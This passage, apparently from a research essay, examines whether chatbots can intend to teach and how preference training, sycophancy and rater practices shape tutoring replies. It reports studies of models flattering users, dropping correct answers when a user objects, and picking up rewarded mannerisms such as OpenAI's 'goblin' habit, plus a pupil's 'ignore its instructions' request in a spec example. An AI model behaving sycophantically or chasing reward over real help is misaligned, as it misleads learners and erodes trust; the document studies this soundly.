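The judgements about the bat and the slip of the tongue could both be right, though they seem to support opposite conclusions. An intention may select one of two meanings a word already has without giving the word those meanings. This matters little for teaching, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from chatbots, so a pupil could learn algebra from a hint even if it were meaningless.

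Their reason for denying that chatbots have intentions bears more directly on teaching. They argue that models trained only on text have no information about the things words refer to, and so cannot intend to refer to them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, which links cats causally to the model, and that many models now process images too. The argument against intentions is even weaker for a pupil's mistake, because the line 3x = 25 is text that the model receives directly.

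Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, offer a different reason for scepticism. They regard language models as powerful imitators and as cultural technologies, which help people pass on what others have already worked out. They tested whether models could discover new tools and causal structures, and concluded that the kinds of innovation small children produce may take more than large amounts of language and image data. Those tests used early models, so they are a poor guide to what current ones can discover, but the idea that models transmit what people know doesn't depend on the tests. Web text includes many explanations by people who meant to teach, and a chatbot that gives a patient hint may be passing on their skill without having any intention of its own.

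This is a good explanation of where a chatbot's teaching behaviour comes from, but it does not show that the chatbot can only repeat what it learned. People also learn how to teach from others. Some of the text that models learn from shows tutors changing course after a pupil's mistake, and a model that has learned to do this will respond to new pupils in a way that no book can. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains, but it treats the idea that they are unified subjects with stable goals as a misconception.

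### What the agent would stop doing

Ward and colleagues define intention in a way that researchers can apply to a model's behaviour. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once that other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob wouldn't want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

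In the formal version, an agent that follows policy π intends to cause the outcomes Y if there is some alternative policy π′ for which

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

Here U is the agent's utility, a number measuring how good the result is by the agent's own standard, and E is the average over possible situations. To exclude side effects, the definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes or situations meets the condition.

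Suppose a tutor assigns a value of 1 to the pupil's learning and subtracts 0.2 for the time it takes to give a hint. Only the hint will teach the pupil, so it is worth 0.8 and the full solution is worth 0. If the pupil were sure to learn either way, the solution would be worth 1, and the tutor would choose it over the hint. The tutor therefore gives the hint with the intention that the pupil learns.

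Now suppose a chatbot values a good rating at 1, loses the same 0.2 by giving a hint, and gets good ratings only for hints. The hint is again worth 0.8 and the solution 0. If the pupil were guaranteed to learn either way, the solution would still be worth 0, but if the good rating were guaranteed, the solution would be worth 1, more than the hint. The chatbot therefore intends to get the rating, and the pupil's learning is a side effect, even though the chatbot gives the same hint.

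Nobody can observe a chatbot's utility directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition of intention, which tests whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is fixed in advance. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only for a strictly higher utility. Real models meet these conditions only approximately.

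The researchers tried the test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that it intended the user to get help. In another case, the researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting at a yellow fruit once the user said "banana", but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

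The test can mislead. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless.

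A test of teaching would face the same problem. If a pupil says "I already know how to isolate x", a chatbot might stop giving hints because the pupil has learned, or because the remark sounds like a request for the answer. Comparing this pupil with one who says only that they are in a hurry would help. If the chatbot stops giving hints to that pupil too, its behaviour is no evidence that it was aiming at learning.

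The study of character traits applied a similar test to 669 multiple-choice questions, 353 of them about helpfulness. In one, a user is struggling to save money, and the model chooses from five suggestions, of which two are helpful, one is neutral and two are unhelpful. If it suggests making a budget, the researchers ask again and add that the user already has one. The model passes if its first choice was helpful and its second is the other helpful suggestion or the neutral one. Choosing at random would succeed 16% of the time (2/5 × 2/5).

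| Model | Before chat tuning | Before chat tuning, with two examples in the prompt | After chat tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 25% | 40% | 84% |
| Llama 2 13b | 6% | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 2 70b | 35% | 86% | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22b | 72% | 93% | 92% |

Chat tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, raised all four scores. But for the two largest models, putting two examples in the prompt had about the same effect. Those models could already adjust their advice this way before tuning, and tuning made doing so their default. The comparison doesn't separate preference training from imitation, so it can't show what raters' choices contributed.

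Ward and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may miss the complexity of real situations, and that GPT-4 was tested on questions it had written itself. The test also changes the circumstances only once. A model that switches from suggesting a budget to suggesting lower spending has taken account of what the user has done, but it may have no lasting aim of helping the user save money.

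### Communicating and teaching

Stone and Stojnić's remaining reason applies only to communicative intentions. Even if a chatbot aimed to change the user's mind, Grice's account would require the user to change their mind because they recognised that aim. Stone and Stojnić ask what this could mean for a reward that depends on the text. But a teaching goal doesn't require such recognition. A tutor can put problems in a helpful order, wanting the pupil to learn from them, without caring whether the pupil notices the reason for the order.

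An agent can have a teaching goal without favouring texts that convey a particular proposition. For example, a tutor can ask "What would get rid of the 5?" to help a pupil learn, even though the question asserts nothing. A chatbot could therefore have a teaching goal without having communicative intentions, and researchers can test for that goal in its behaviour.

Pedagogical intent is harder to establish because, as Bratman argues, intending to do something involves being committed to it. Tests with a cooperative pupil can't distinguish a committed tutor from a chatbot that seeks approval, since both will keep giving hints. If the pupil loses patience and asks for the answer before being able to solve the equation alone, the chatbot will give it, but the committed tutor will keep helping the pupil work it out.

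## What ordinary preference training rewards

Training a chatbot for general helpfulness tends to reward giving the answer, which affects whether it keeps helping an impatient pupil. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) warned in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, a report on an early Google tutor, that being "helpful" in the usual sense may often be at odds with learning. For example, pupils can get homework answers without doing the practice the homework was for.

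### One reply at a time

When a rater compares a worked solution to 3x + 5 = 20 with a hint, the rater can already see all the benefits of the solution. The benefits of the hint appear only when the pupil subtracts the 5, or a week later when the pupil meets a similar equation.

Suppose raters score the solution 0.8 and the hint 0.5, and the pupil solves the next equation alone 70% of the time after the hint but only 30% of the time after the solution. If solving the next equation added 1 point, the hint would average 1.2 points in total and the solution 1.1. A reward based only on the reply favours the solution, 0.8 to 0.5.

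*CollabLLM* (2025) trains a model by continuing each conversation with a simulated user and scoring a reply by its estimated effect on the whole exchange. On tasks such as writing a document together, this improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the baselines. In a study with 201 people, it raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. But a satisfied user who finishes sooner has not necessarily learned anything, so rewarding a reply's longer-term effect favours teaching only if the final score depends on what the pupil can do.

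Raters are also poor stand-ins for the learner. Lambert describes it as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Using someone else might reduce flattery, but it makes long conversations impractical to collect because they have to continue in real time. When the task is teaching, a rater who types in an equation to test a chatbot probably already knows how to solve it, and a rater who judges someone else's conversation doesn't find out what that person learned.

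Reward models fitted to general preferences are therefore an unreliable guide to tutoring. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) trained a small reward model on replies to pupils' mistakes. In 74% of pairs, it picked the reply that people preferred, against 50% for guessing, and it outperformed larger general-purpose reward models. The four people who gave the preferences had degrees in computing or language technology. They put factual accuracy first, then identifying the mistake, then guiding the pupil step by step, though they preferred giving the solution if guidance had already failed. So people can reward teaching behaviour when the task calls for it, even though these four never saw whether a pupil learned.

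Skill at a task doesn't guarantee skill at teaching it. On *CSTutorBench* (2026), a test of small models as programming tutors, two general-purpose Qwen models scored 79% and 78%, while one specialised for code scored 52%. The results also showed a tension between general helpfulness and effective teaching, most clearly in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### How much help to give

Giving the answer isn't always bad teaching. The learning scientists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of how much help to give. Too much help leaves pupils with nothing to work out, and too little leaves them stuck or practising their mistakes.

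*Assistance dilemma*, from the research group LearnLab, calls this a central battleground of the "education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and drill and supporters of discovery. LearnLab doesn't expect either side to be proved right. It proposes measuring separate dimensions of help, such as how soon feedback comes and how much time pupils spend studying examples instead of solving problems, and finding the best level for a given goal and state of the pupil's knowledge. Early work suggested that a middle level is usually best, such as alternating worked examples with problems that pupils solve with a tutor's support.

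A single preference comparison may not include the goal or what the pupil already knows. If a beginner and a pupil checking an answer type the same equation and nothing else, the reward model has to give a given hint the same score for both. It can learn which level of help raters prefer for the user they imagine, but that may be the wrong level for either pupil.

In developers' written specifications, whether a model should teach depends on context. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, included an example in which a developer sets up a maths tutor for ninth-graders and tells it to offer hints before the full answer. When the pupil tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the recommended reply keeps guiding the pupil, because the developer asked for that.

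Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement about the user. In it, Anthropic notes that someone who asks for help with code may not want to learn to program, although some people do. It asks Claude to consider whether users would endorse their reliance on Claude if they thought about it, and whether that reliance is in their long-term interest. In these passages, neither company makes teaching the default response to an ordinary request. Anthropic's standard is closer to the assistance dilemma but harder for raters to apply, because they seldom know what a user would endorse on reflection.

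### Feeling taught

Learners might judge teaching better than raters do, if they know what they understood. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do in two introductory physics courses at Harvard.

In the twelfth week of each course, the researchers randomly split the students into two groups for two classes. One group had an active class on static equilibrium and then a lecture on fluids. The other had a lecture on equilibrium and then an active class on fluids. In the active classes, students tried each problem in small groups while the instructor went round asking questions and offering help, and then the instructor gave the full solution. In the lectures, the instructor went straight to the same solution. Both formats used the same slides and handouts.

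After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The researcher who wrote the tests had not seen the course materials. Among the 149 students, active classes raised test scores by 0.46 standard deviations but lowered students' ratings of their own learning by 0.56. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in an active class scored higher on the test than about 68% of students in a lecture, but rated their own learning higher than only about 29% of them did.

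Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of this to fluency, since students feel they understand when an explanation is smooth and feel they are failing when they struggle with a problem. Students who thought the instructor was effective reported a feeling of learning 0.51 standard deviations higher, and in that analysis the type of class made no significant difference. In interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Feelings of learning matched test results better among students who already knew more physics, which suggests that beginners, who most need teaching, judge it least accurately.

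The experiment involved no chatbots, and it tested students immediately after class, so it didn't measure what they remembered later. Still, it gives a good reason to doubt that pupils' ratings would reward teaching. A rater who reads a fluent solution gets the same misleading cue without attempting the problem. But the results don't support refusing to give answers, because students in the active classes also saw the full solution after trying the problem.

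Beginners' preferences can change. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining active learning and how misleading fluency can be. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their feelings about the effectiveness of active learning had significantly improved. A similar briefing might help raters, but they would still be guessing what a pupil had learned.

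### Agreeing with the pupil

Teaching often means telling people that they are wrong, but a sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) recounts their finding that both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Many researchers concluded that preference training was the main cause of sycophancy, but newer studies suggest a more complicated explanation.

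Raters have a fairly weak preference for answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used an AI grader to score how much answers in three sets of human preference data agreed with the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

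The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a valid factual claim. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that data with many valid claims might favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded.

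Even a weak preference can have large effects if training pushes hard on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Their result applies to any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, so it covers handover as well as flattery. For the ideal policy described earlier, preference training makes a behaviour more common on a given prompt exactly when

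E[exp(r/β) | behaviour present] > E[exp(r/β) | behaviour absent]

Here r is the score and β is the penalty strength, both from that policy's formula, and each average is over the starting model's answers. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones.

A reward model can score hints higher than full solutions on average and still train a model to give more solutions. Suppose a model writes hints and solutions equally often. Every hint scores 1. Nine solutions in ten score 0, and the tenth is so clear and complete that it scores 3, so the average solution scores 0.3. With gentle training, at β = 10, the average of exp(r/β) is about 1.04 for solutions and 1.11 for hints, and solutions fall slightly to 48% of answers. With strong training, at β = 0.5, the averages are about 41.2 and 7.4, and solutions rise to 85%.

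Shapira and colleagues also show how a bias among raters can produce the scores that cause this, and in their experiments reward models often scored agreement above correction. The effect again depends on the starting model. If it almost never agrees with a false claim, training at moderate strength will hardly change that.

Measurements of real models suggest that much sycophancy arises before preference training. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training, measuring how often they abandoned correct answers, echoed users' opinions and flattered people who asked for personal advice. After imitation training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. SmolLM3's sycophancy score for personal advice,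 for example, rose from 41% to 77% during imitation training, then fell to 74% after preference training.

These results don't rule out human raters as a cause of flattery. No rater chose between the answers in SmolLM3's and OLMo 3's preference pairs, so for those two models the preference stage doesn't show the effect of raters' choices. Imitation data also often contain answers from other chatbots, which may have learned to flatter from raters. But raters are clearly not the only cause. OLMo 3's tendency to echo opinions rose from 82% to 94% after preference training, in a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

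Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain some of the disagreement by distinguishing deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", from giving up an answer when the user objects.

To study deference, they measured how firmly a model held its answer and how far a claim favoring a wrong answer moved it. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the suggested wrong one 0.1, the right answer leads by ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. A claim that reduces this lead by 1.9 leaves the answer unchanged. The same reduction would change the answer of a model that began at 0.5 and 0.25, a lead of about 0.7. Counting only changed answers would make the first model look less deferential, although the claim influenced both equally.

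Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families. Every model that had only been through pretraining already showed deference, giving more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", these models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave way more often. When the user suggested a different answer, most of the further-trained models gave up answers they held firmly as often as ones they held loosely.

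The habit of giving way probably harms a pupil more. If a tutor correctly says to subtract the 5, then retracts this because the pupil objects, it confirms the pupil's mistake. The multiple-choice tests don't measure how often this happens in lessons, but they do show that a model can retract a correction without being persuaded by a reason.

### Informing people and sparing their feelings

Sycophancy tests mostly count failures. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, tried to measure the competing aims behind what a model says. The study, which first appeared under the title *Inside You Are Many Wolves*, uses an existing theory of how people choose polite remarks. Someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the baker asks how it tasted. The theory values each possible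 remark u at

U(u) = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

U_inf measures how well the remark conveys the true rating, U_soc how good it makes the listener feel, and U_pre how well it presents the speaker as having a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The weights ω set how much each one counts, and speakers tend to choose remarks with high total value.

A speaker describing a one-star cake might call it "terrible" or "not amazing". In this example, "terrible" would make a listener 80% sure of one star and expect 1.2 stars on average, while "not amazing" would make the listener 30% sure and expect 2.2. The theory measures information by the logarithm of that certainty and kindness by the expected stars. Leaving aside self-presentation, a phrase's score is the weighted sum of the two. With weights of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness, "terrible" scores higher, at 0.06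 against −0.52. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, "not amazing" scores higher, at 0.84 against 0.63. Researchers can reverse this calculation to infer the weights that best explain a model's choices.

Murthy and colleagues did this throughout the preference training of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using two preference datasets and two training methods. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. Both models gave more weight to feelings after training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness, and more weight to information after training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions. But the starting model mattered more than the data or the method. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout, and training on the same preferences did not make the two models converge.

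The preference data therefore changed the balance between informing people and sparing their feelings, but earlier training had largely set the limits of that change. The weights describe choices among eight remarks in invented scenes, and a model may behave differently when it writes freely. More importantly, informing someone isn't the same as teaching them. An honest verdict on the cake doesn't show the baker how to make a better one. "x = 5" conveys the answer better than any hint, so training that gives more weight to information could even encourage models to hand over the answer.

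### A mentor's manner

Training can also reward a teacher's manner directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to an optional personality called "Nerdy", whose prompt described the chatbot as a playful and "wise AI mentor" with a passion for knowledge and critical thinking.

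The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

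OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model gave these scores, so the case is not specifically evidence about human raters. It does show how rewarding a teacher's manner can go wrong. The reward was for sounding like a particular kind of mentor, and a playful metaphor helps a response sound that way whether or not the user learns anything. Rewarding a model for sounding patient or Socratic could similarly favour stock encouragement and needless questions.

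Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately produced a milder effect. They trained a small Llama model with AI graders whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the rubrics emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to increase such agreement, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. A grader can confuse supportiveness with sycophancy, though a tutor can be supportive without being sycophantic.

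Mentions of goblins also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, which had earned the reward. During training, they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples GPT-5.5 was trained to imitate, and describes a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become examples for further training. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

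A habit of giving hints might spread in the same way from a tutoring mode to ordinary conversations. The chatbot would then give hints across many subjects and settings, as an agent that intended to teach would, even if its training had rewarded it only for sounding like a good tutor.

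## Who the human raters are

Developers mostly rely on contractors to compare answers. More is publicly known about the few dozen who worked for OpenAI in 2022 than about the tens of thousands who do such work today. Contractors' instructions and deadlines affect their judgments, including whether they prefer a hint or a worked solution.

### The first pools

OpenAI's early papers on human feedback included short surveys of the raters. Twenty-one raters answered the survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American.

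Two years later, OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers. In the screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and Ouyang and colleagues checked how often the candidates agreed with them. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate requests, which the researchers graded out of 7, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, but looked for about 75% agreement and an average grade of 6.

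This test favoured people who already judged as the researchers did. That suits one role Coyne describes, in which raters extend the designers' judgement to new cases, but the test is a poor way to find people who would notice a teaching method the researchers had overlooked.

Anthropic recruited raters differently for the chatbot research it published in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of what developers had published about six families of models, compiles the details of both pools.

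| | OpenAI, InstructGPT | Anthropic, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Where raters were from | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% US | All based in the US |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or under |
| Education | 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree | Over 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree |
| How chosen | Screening test, including agreement with the researchers | "Master" workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, mainly the most prolific; later also Upwork |
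| What they were told | Detailed instructions, revised as the project went on | Guidelines with examples, but wide freedom to interpret them |
| Agreement | 73% with one another | About 63% with Anthropic's researchers |

Both pools had similar numbers of men and women, and 68% of Anthropic's raters were White. The OpenAI percentages come from 19 people, fewer than half of the pool, so one person accounts for about five percentage points. Neither profile records whether any raters had taught.

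OpenAI's raters received long written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The published excerpt, which OpenAI used for its final evaluations, defines a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user "solve their task". Outputs were also supposed to use clear language and avoid rambling. In borderline cases, raters were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Someone who sent 3x + 5 = 20 to a customer assistant would probably expect to be told that x = 5, so this rule would have given raters a reason to choose the solution over the hint.

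Anthropic gave its workers much more freedom than OpenAI gave its raters. They typed their own requests, saw two replies at each turn and chose which one to continue from. The company mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping for varied data and the wisdom of the crowd, and it did not remove workers whose choices were unusual. Workers could therefore reward hints if they enjoyed being taught, or solutions if they wanted quick answers. They also saw how the conversation went after the reply they chose, which OpenAI's raters did not.

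DeepMind took a third approach with Sparrow, a chatbot it described in 2022. Its researchers wrote 23 rules, such as not giving medical advice, and raters judged which reply they preferred and whether replies broke particular rules. Kirk and colleagues found in their review that such projects also collect adversarial examples, in which raters try to make the model fail. Specific rules leave less to raters' taste, but they would reward teaching only if one of them required it.

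The baseline for the agreement figures is 50%, because two people who choose between two answers at random will agree half the time. If 60% of raters prefer the solution and 40% the hint, two raters picked at random will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely more than chance. Agreement would be 73% if raters split about 84 to 16 on every comparison.

Researchers don't agree with one another much more than contractors do. In OpenAI's summarisation project, the researchers agreed 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group without giving them the screening test, and this group agreed 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened group. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the screening worked. These averages also don't measure how far raters agree about explanations, since open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the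 InstructGPT prompts.

### Outsourced raters at Google and OpenAI

Google now gets ratings from thousands of people who work for GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. The Guardian interviewed some of them for a September 2025 report, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli quotes at length in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One "generalist rater" quoted there describes having to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes. Raters were paid $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*.

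Google disputes that these people train its models. It told the Guardian that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is true, the ratings are not a reward in the technical sense. They could still influence the models indirectly, since a company that measures quality this way will tend to keep the versions that score well.

Many raters have to judge subjects they don't know. Google's guidance used to tell them to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", Android Authority reported. In December 2024, Google told GlobalLogic to stop letting raters skip such prompts, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance. InstructGPT's raters, by contrast, could skip requests whose meaning was unclear.

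The problem predates the new rule. In a 2023 passage quoted by OSnews, Bloomberg reported that Google's contract workers were assessing answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise, with some deadlines as short as three minutes. Appen and Accenture employed these workers and paid some of them as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

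Short deadlines probably make raters less likely to reward teaching. A rater can check in a few seconds that x = 5 solves the equation. To judge the hint, the rater has to imagine what a confused pupil would make of it, which takes longer for harder subjects. A rater who can't do the algebra can still compare the two answers for tone, length and confidence.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems American data workers face. The report, by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, draws on 160 survey responses and 15 interviews. People with grievances may be more likely to answer a union's survey, so the survey can't show how common these problems are, but the interviews in the press describe some of the same ones.

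OpenAI's current arrangements are known mainly from leaks. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read requests that people have sent to ChatGPT, summarise what each user seems to want, and rate and critique several replies. According to one guide, replies should show an understanding of the user's intent, help accurately and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to other documents, contractors should discourage flattery and replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as human.

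The second step is useful for teaching because a contractor who writes down what the user wants may notice that the user is trying to learn. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of what the user has used ChatGPT for before, which could show that an equation came from a pupil. But under the quoted guidance, contractors judge whether a reply serves the user's intent, and a pupil often just wants to finish the homework.

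Some of these judgements come from AI rather than people. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors describe colleagues losing their jobs for letting AI do their work, which OpenAI's projects forbid. Some projects have more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document. Some contractors check others' work for signs of AI, such as repeated words or suspiciously fast completion. Mercor, which employs some of the contractors, said it removes anyone it catches, but outsiders can't tell how many it misses.

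Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to Cox that they either picked answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one. They doubted that it made much difference, and a simple calculation supports them as long as such people are rare. Suppose that nine raters in ten prefer the solution to the hint by 60 to 40:

| What the tenth rater does | Recorded share for the solution |
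|---|---|
| Judges like the others | 60% |
| Chooses at random | 59% |
| Deliberately picks the answer they like less | 58% |
| Copies a chatbot that always prefers the solution | 64% |

Random choices mostly add noise to the data, while chatbots' choices bias it in one direction if the chatbots share a bias. So even if they mean no harm, contractors who secretly use AI could distort the data more than the few who sabotage it.

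### The market for experts

Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes generalists, who label large general datasets, from experts, who work on data in their own subjects. Generalists have been more common, but companies now spend heavily on experts. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* reports that Surge AI, which supplies human data to AI developers, had $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024, and that investors later valued Mercor at $10 billion.

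凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) says the reason for this spending is that training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were not reliable enough. No program can check a financial analysis or an advertisement the way it checks code, so developers pay professionals to write detailed rubrics for good work as well as compare answers.

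Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. 凤凰网 profiles one of its workers, a former journalist and content marketer whom it calls Katya. An AI interviewer asked her about her CV, and she agreed to a background check and monitoring software. In her first project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for a good answer. One task took hours. The managers referred only to "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a manager later cancelled it.

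In her next job she rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. This is the clearest documented case of a commercial rater judging something like lessons. Her criteria included how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. A chatbot could do well on both without improving anyone's English, for example by politely correcting a whole paragraph on request and leaving the learner with nothing to work out.

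The way the work was organised made careful judgement harder. Katya's introductory call began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening, and she kept working until she had to sleep because her previous job had ended so suddenly. By contrast, InstructGPT's raters worked closely with the researchers throughout the project, and those who answered its survey mostly enjoyed the work and thought the pay fair. Raters who change projects every few days have less chance to learn what a standard means. If they don't know that a model is meant for learners, they also have no reason to judge it as a tutor.

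Advertised pay varies widely, even within a field. On 4 December 2026, Surge AI was advertising a median of $300 an hour for experts in law, medicine and finance, compared with $24 at Volga Partners, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* from the job board AITraining.jobs. The site counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate, but advertisements don't show what people earned or how much work they got. Generalists are usually at the lower end. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man who started at $15 an hour judging answers for correctness, conciseness and suitability at a subsidiary of Scale AI.

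The experts are not a typical sample of their professions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers taking on a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who are struggling to find jobs. They may all know their subjects well, but someone with a new doctorate in mathematics may never have watched a 14-year-old get stuck on 3x + 5 = 20.

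Teachers work as raters when a company is building an AI tutor. Jurenka and colleagues, for instance, had educators evaluate Google's early tutor. No major developer appears to have published how many teachers rate its general chatbot, although platforms that recruit from CVs could presumably count them.

### Users who vote

Some raters are ChatGPT users who don't think of themselves as raters. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce such a request and presume that the answers help to train a later reward model. In May 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it had used a similar signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to help train an update to GPT-4o that it had withdrawn for being too sycophantic.

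Unlike contractors, users know why they asked, and they find out whether they can follow the reply. But they rate replies only if they feel like it, and nobody tells them what standard to apply. A pupil who wants the homework finished will vote for the solution, while one who tries the hint and learns from it may close the window without voting. Well over a billion people use chatbots, so their votes could easily outnumber those of any hired pool, though companies don't publish how much weight they give users' votes.

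Some people have also rated answers without using a chatbot. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons drawn from Reddit, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, before training them on its workers' choices. Anthropic used votes from the sites' users as the preferences. Many people on Stack Exchange vote for explanations that helped them with their own problems, so this data may contain more evidence about learning than contractors' choices do. It also contains votes for answers that people simply copied.

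### Datasets that record their raters

Academic and corporate researchers have publicly released preference data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, drawn from its 2022 pool, was an early example, but each record contains only a conversation with the chosen and rejected replies, so nobody can use it to check whether, for example, older workers preferred different answers. Two later datasets link judgements to the people who made them.

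| Dataset | Judgements | Raters | Information about each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | About 160,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers in the US | None |
| PRISM (2024) | Scores for replies in 8,011 conversations | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Background and a survey of their views on chatbots |
| Community Alignment (Meta, 2025) | Nearly 200,000 comparisons | Over 3,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Background, such as age, education and political views |

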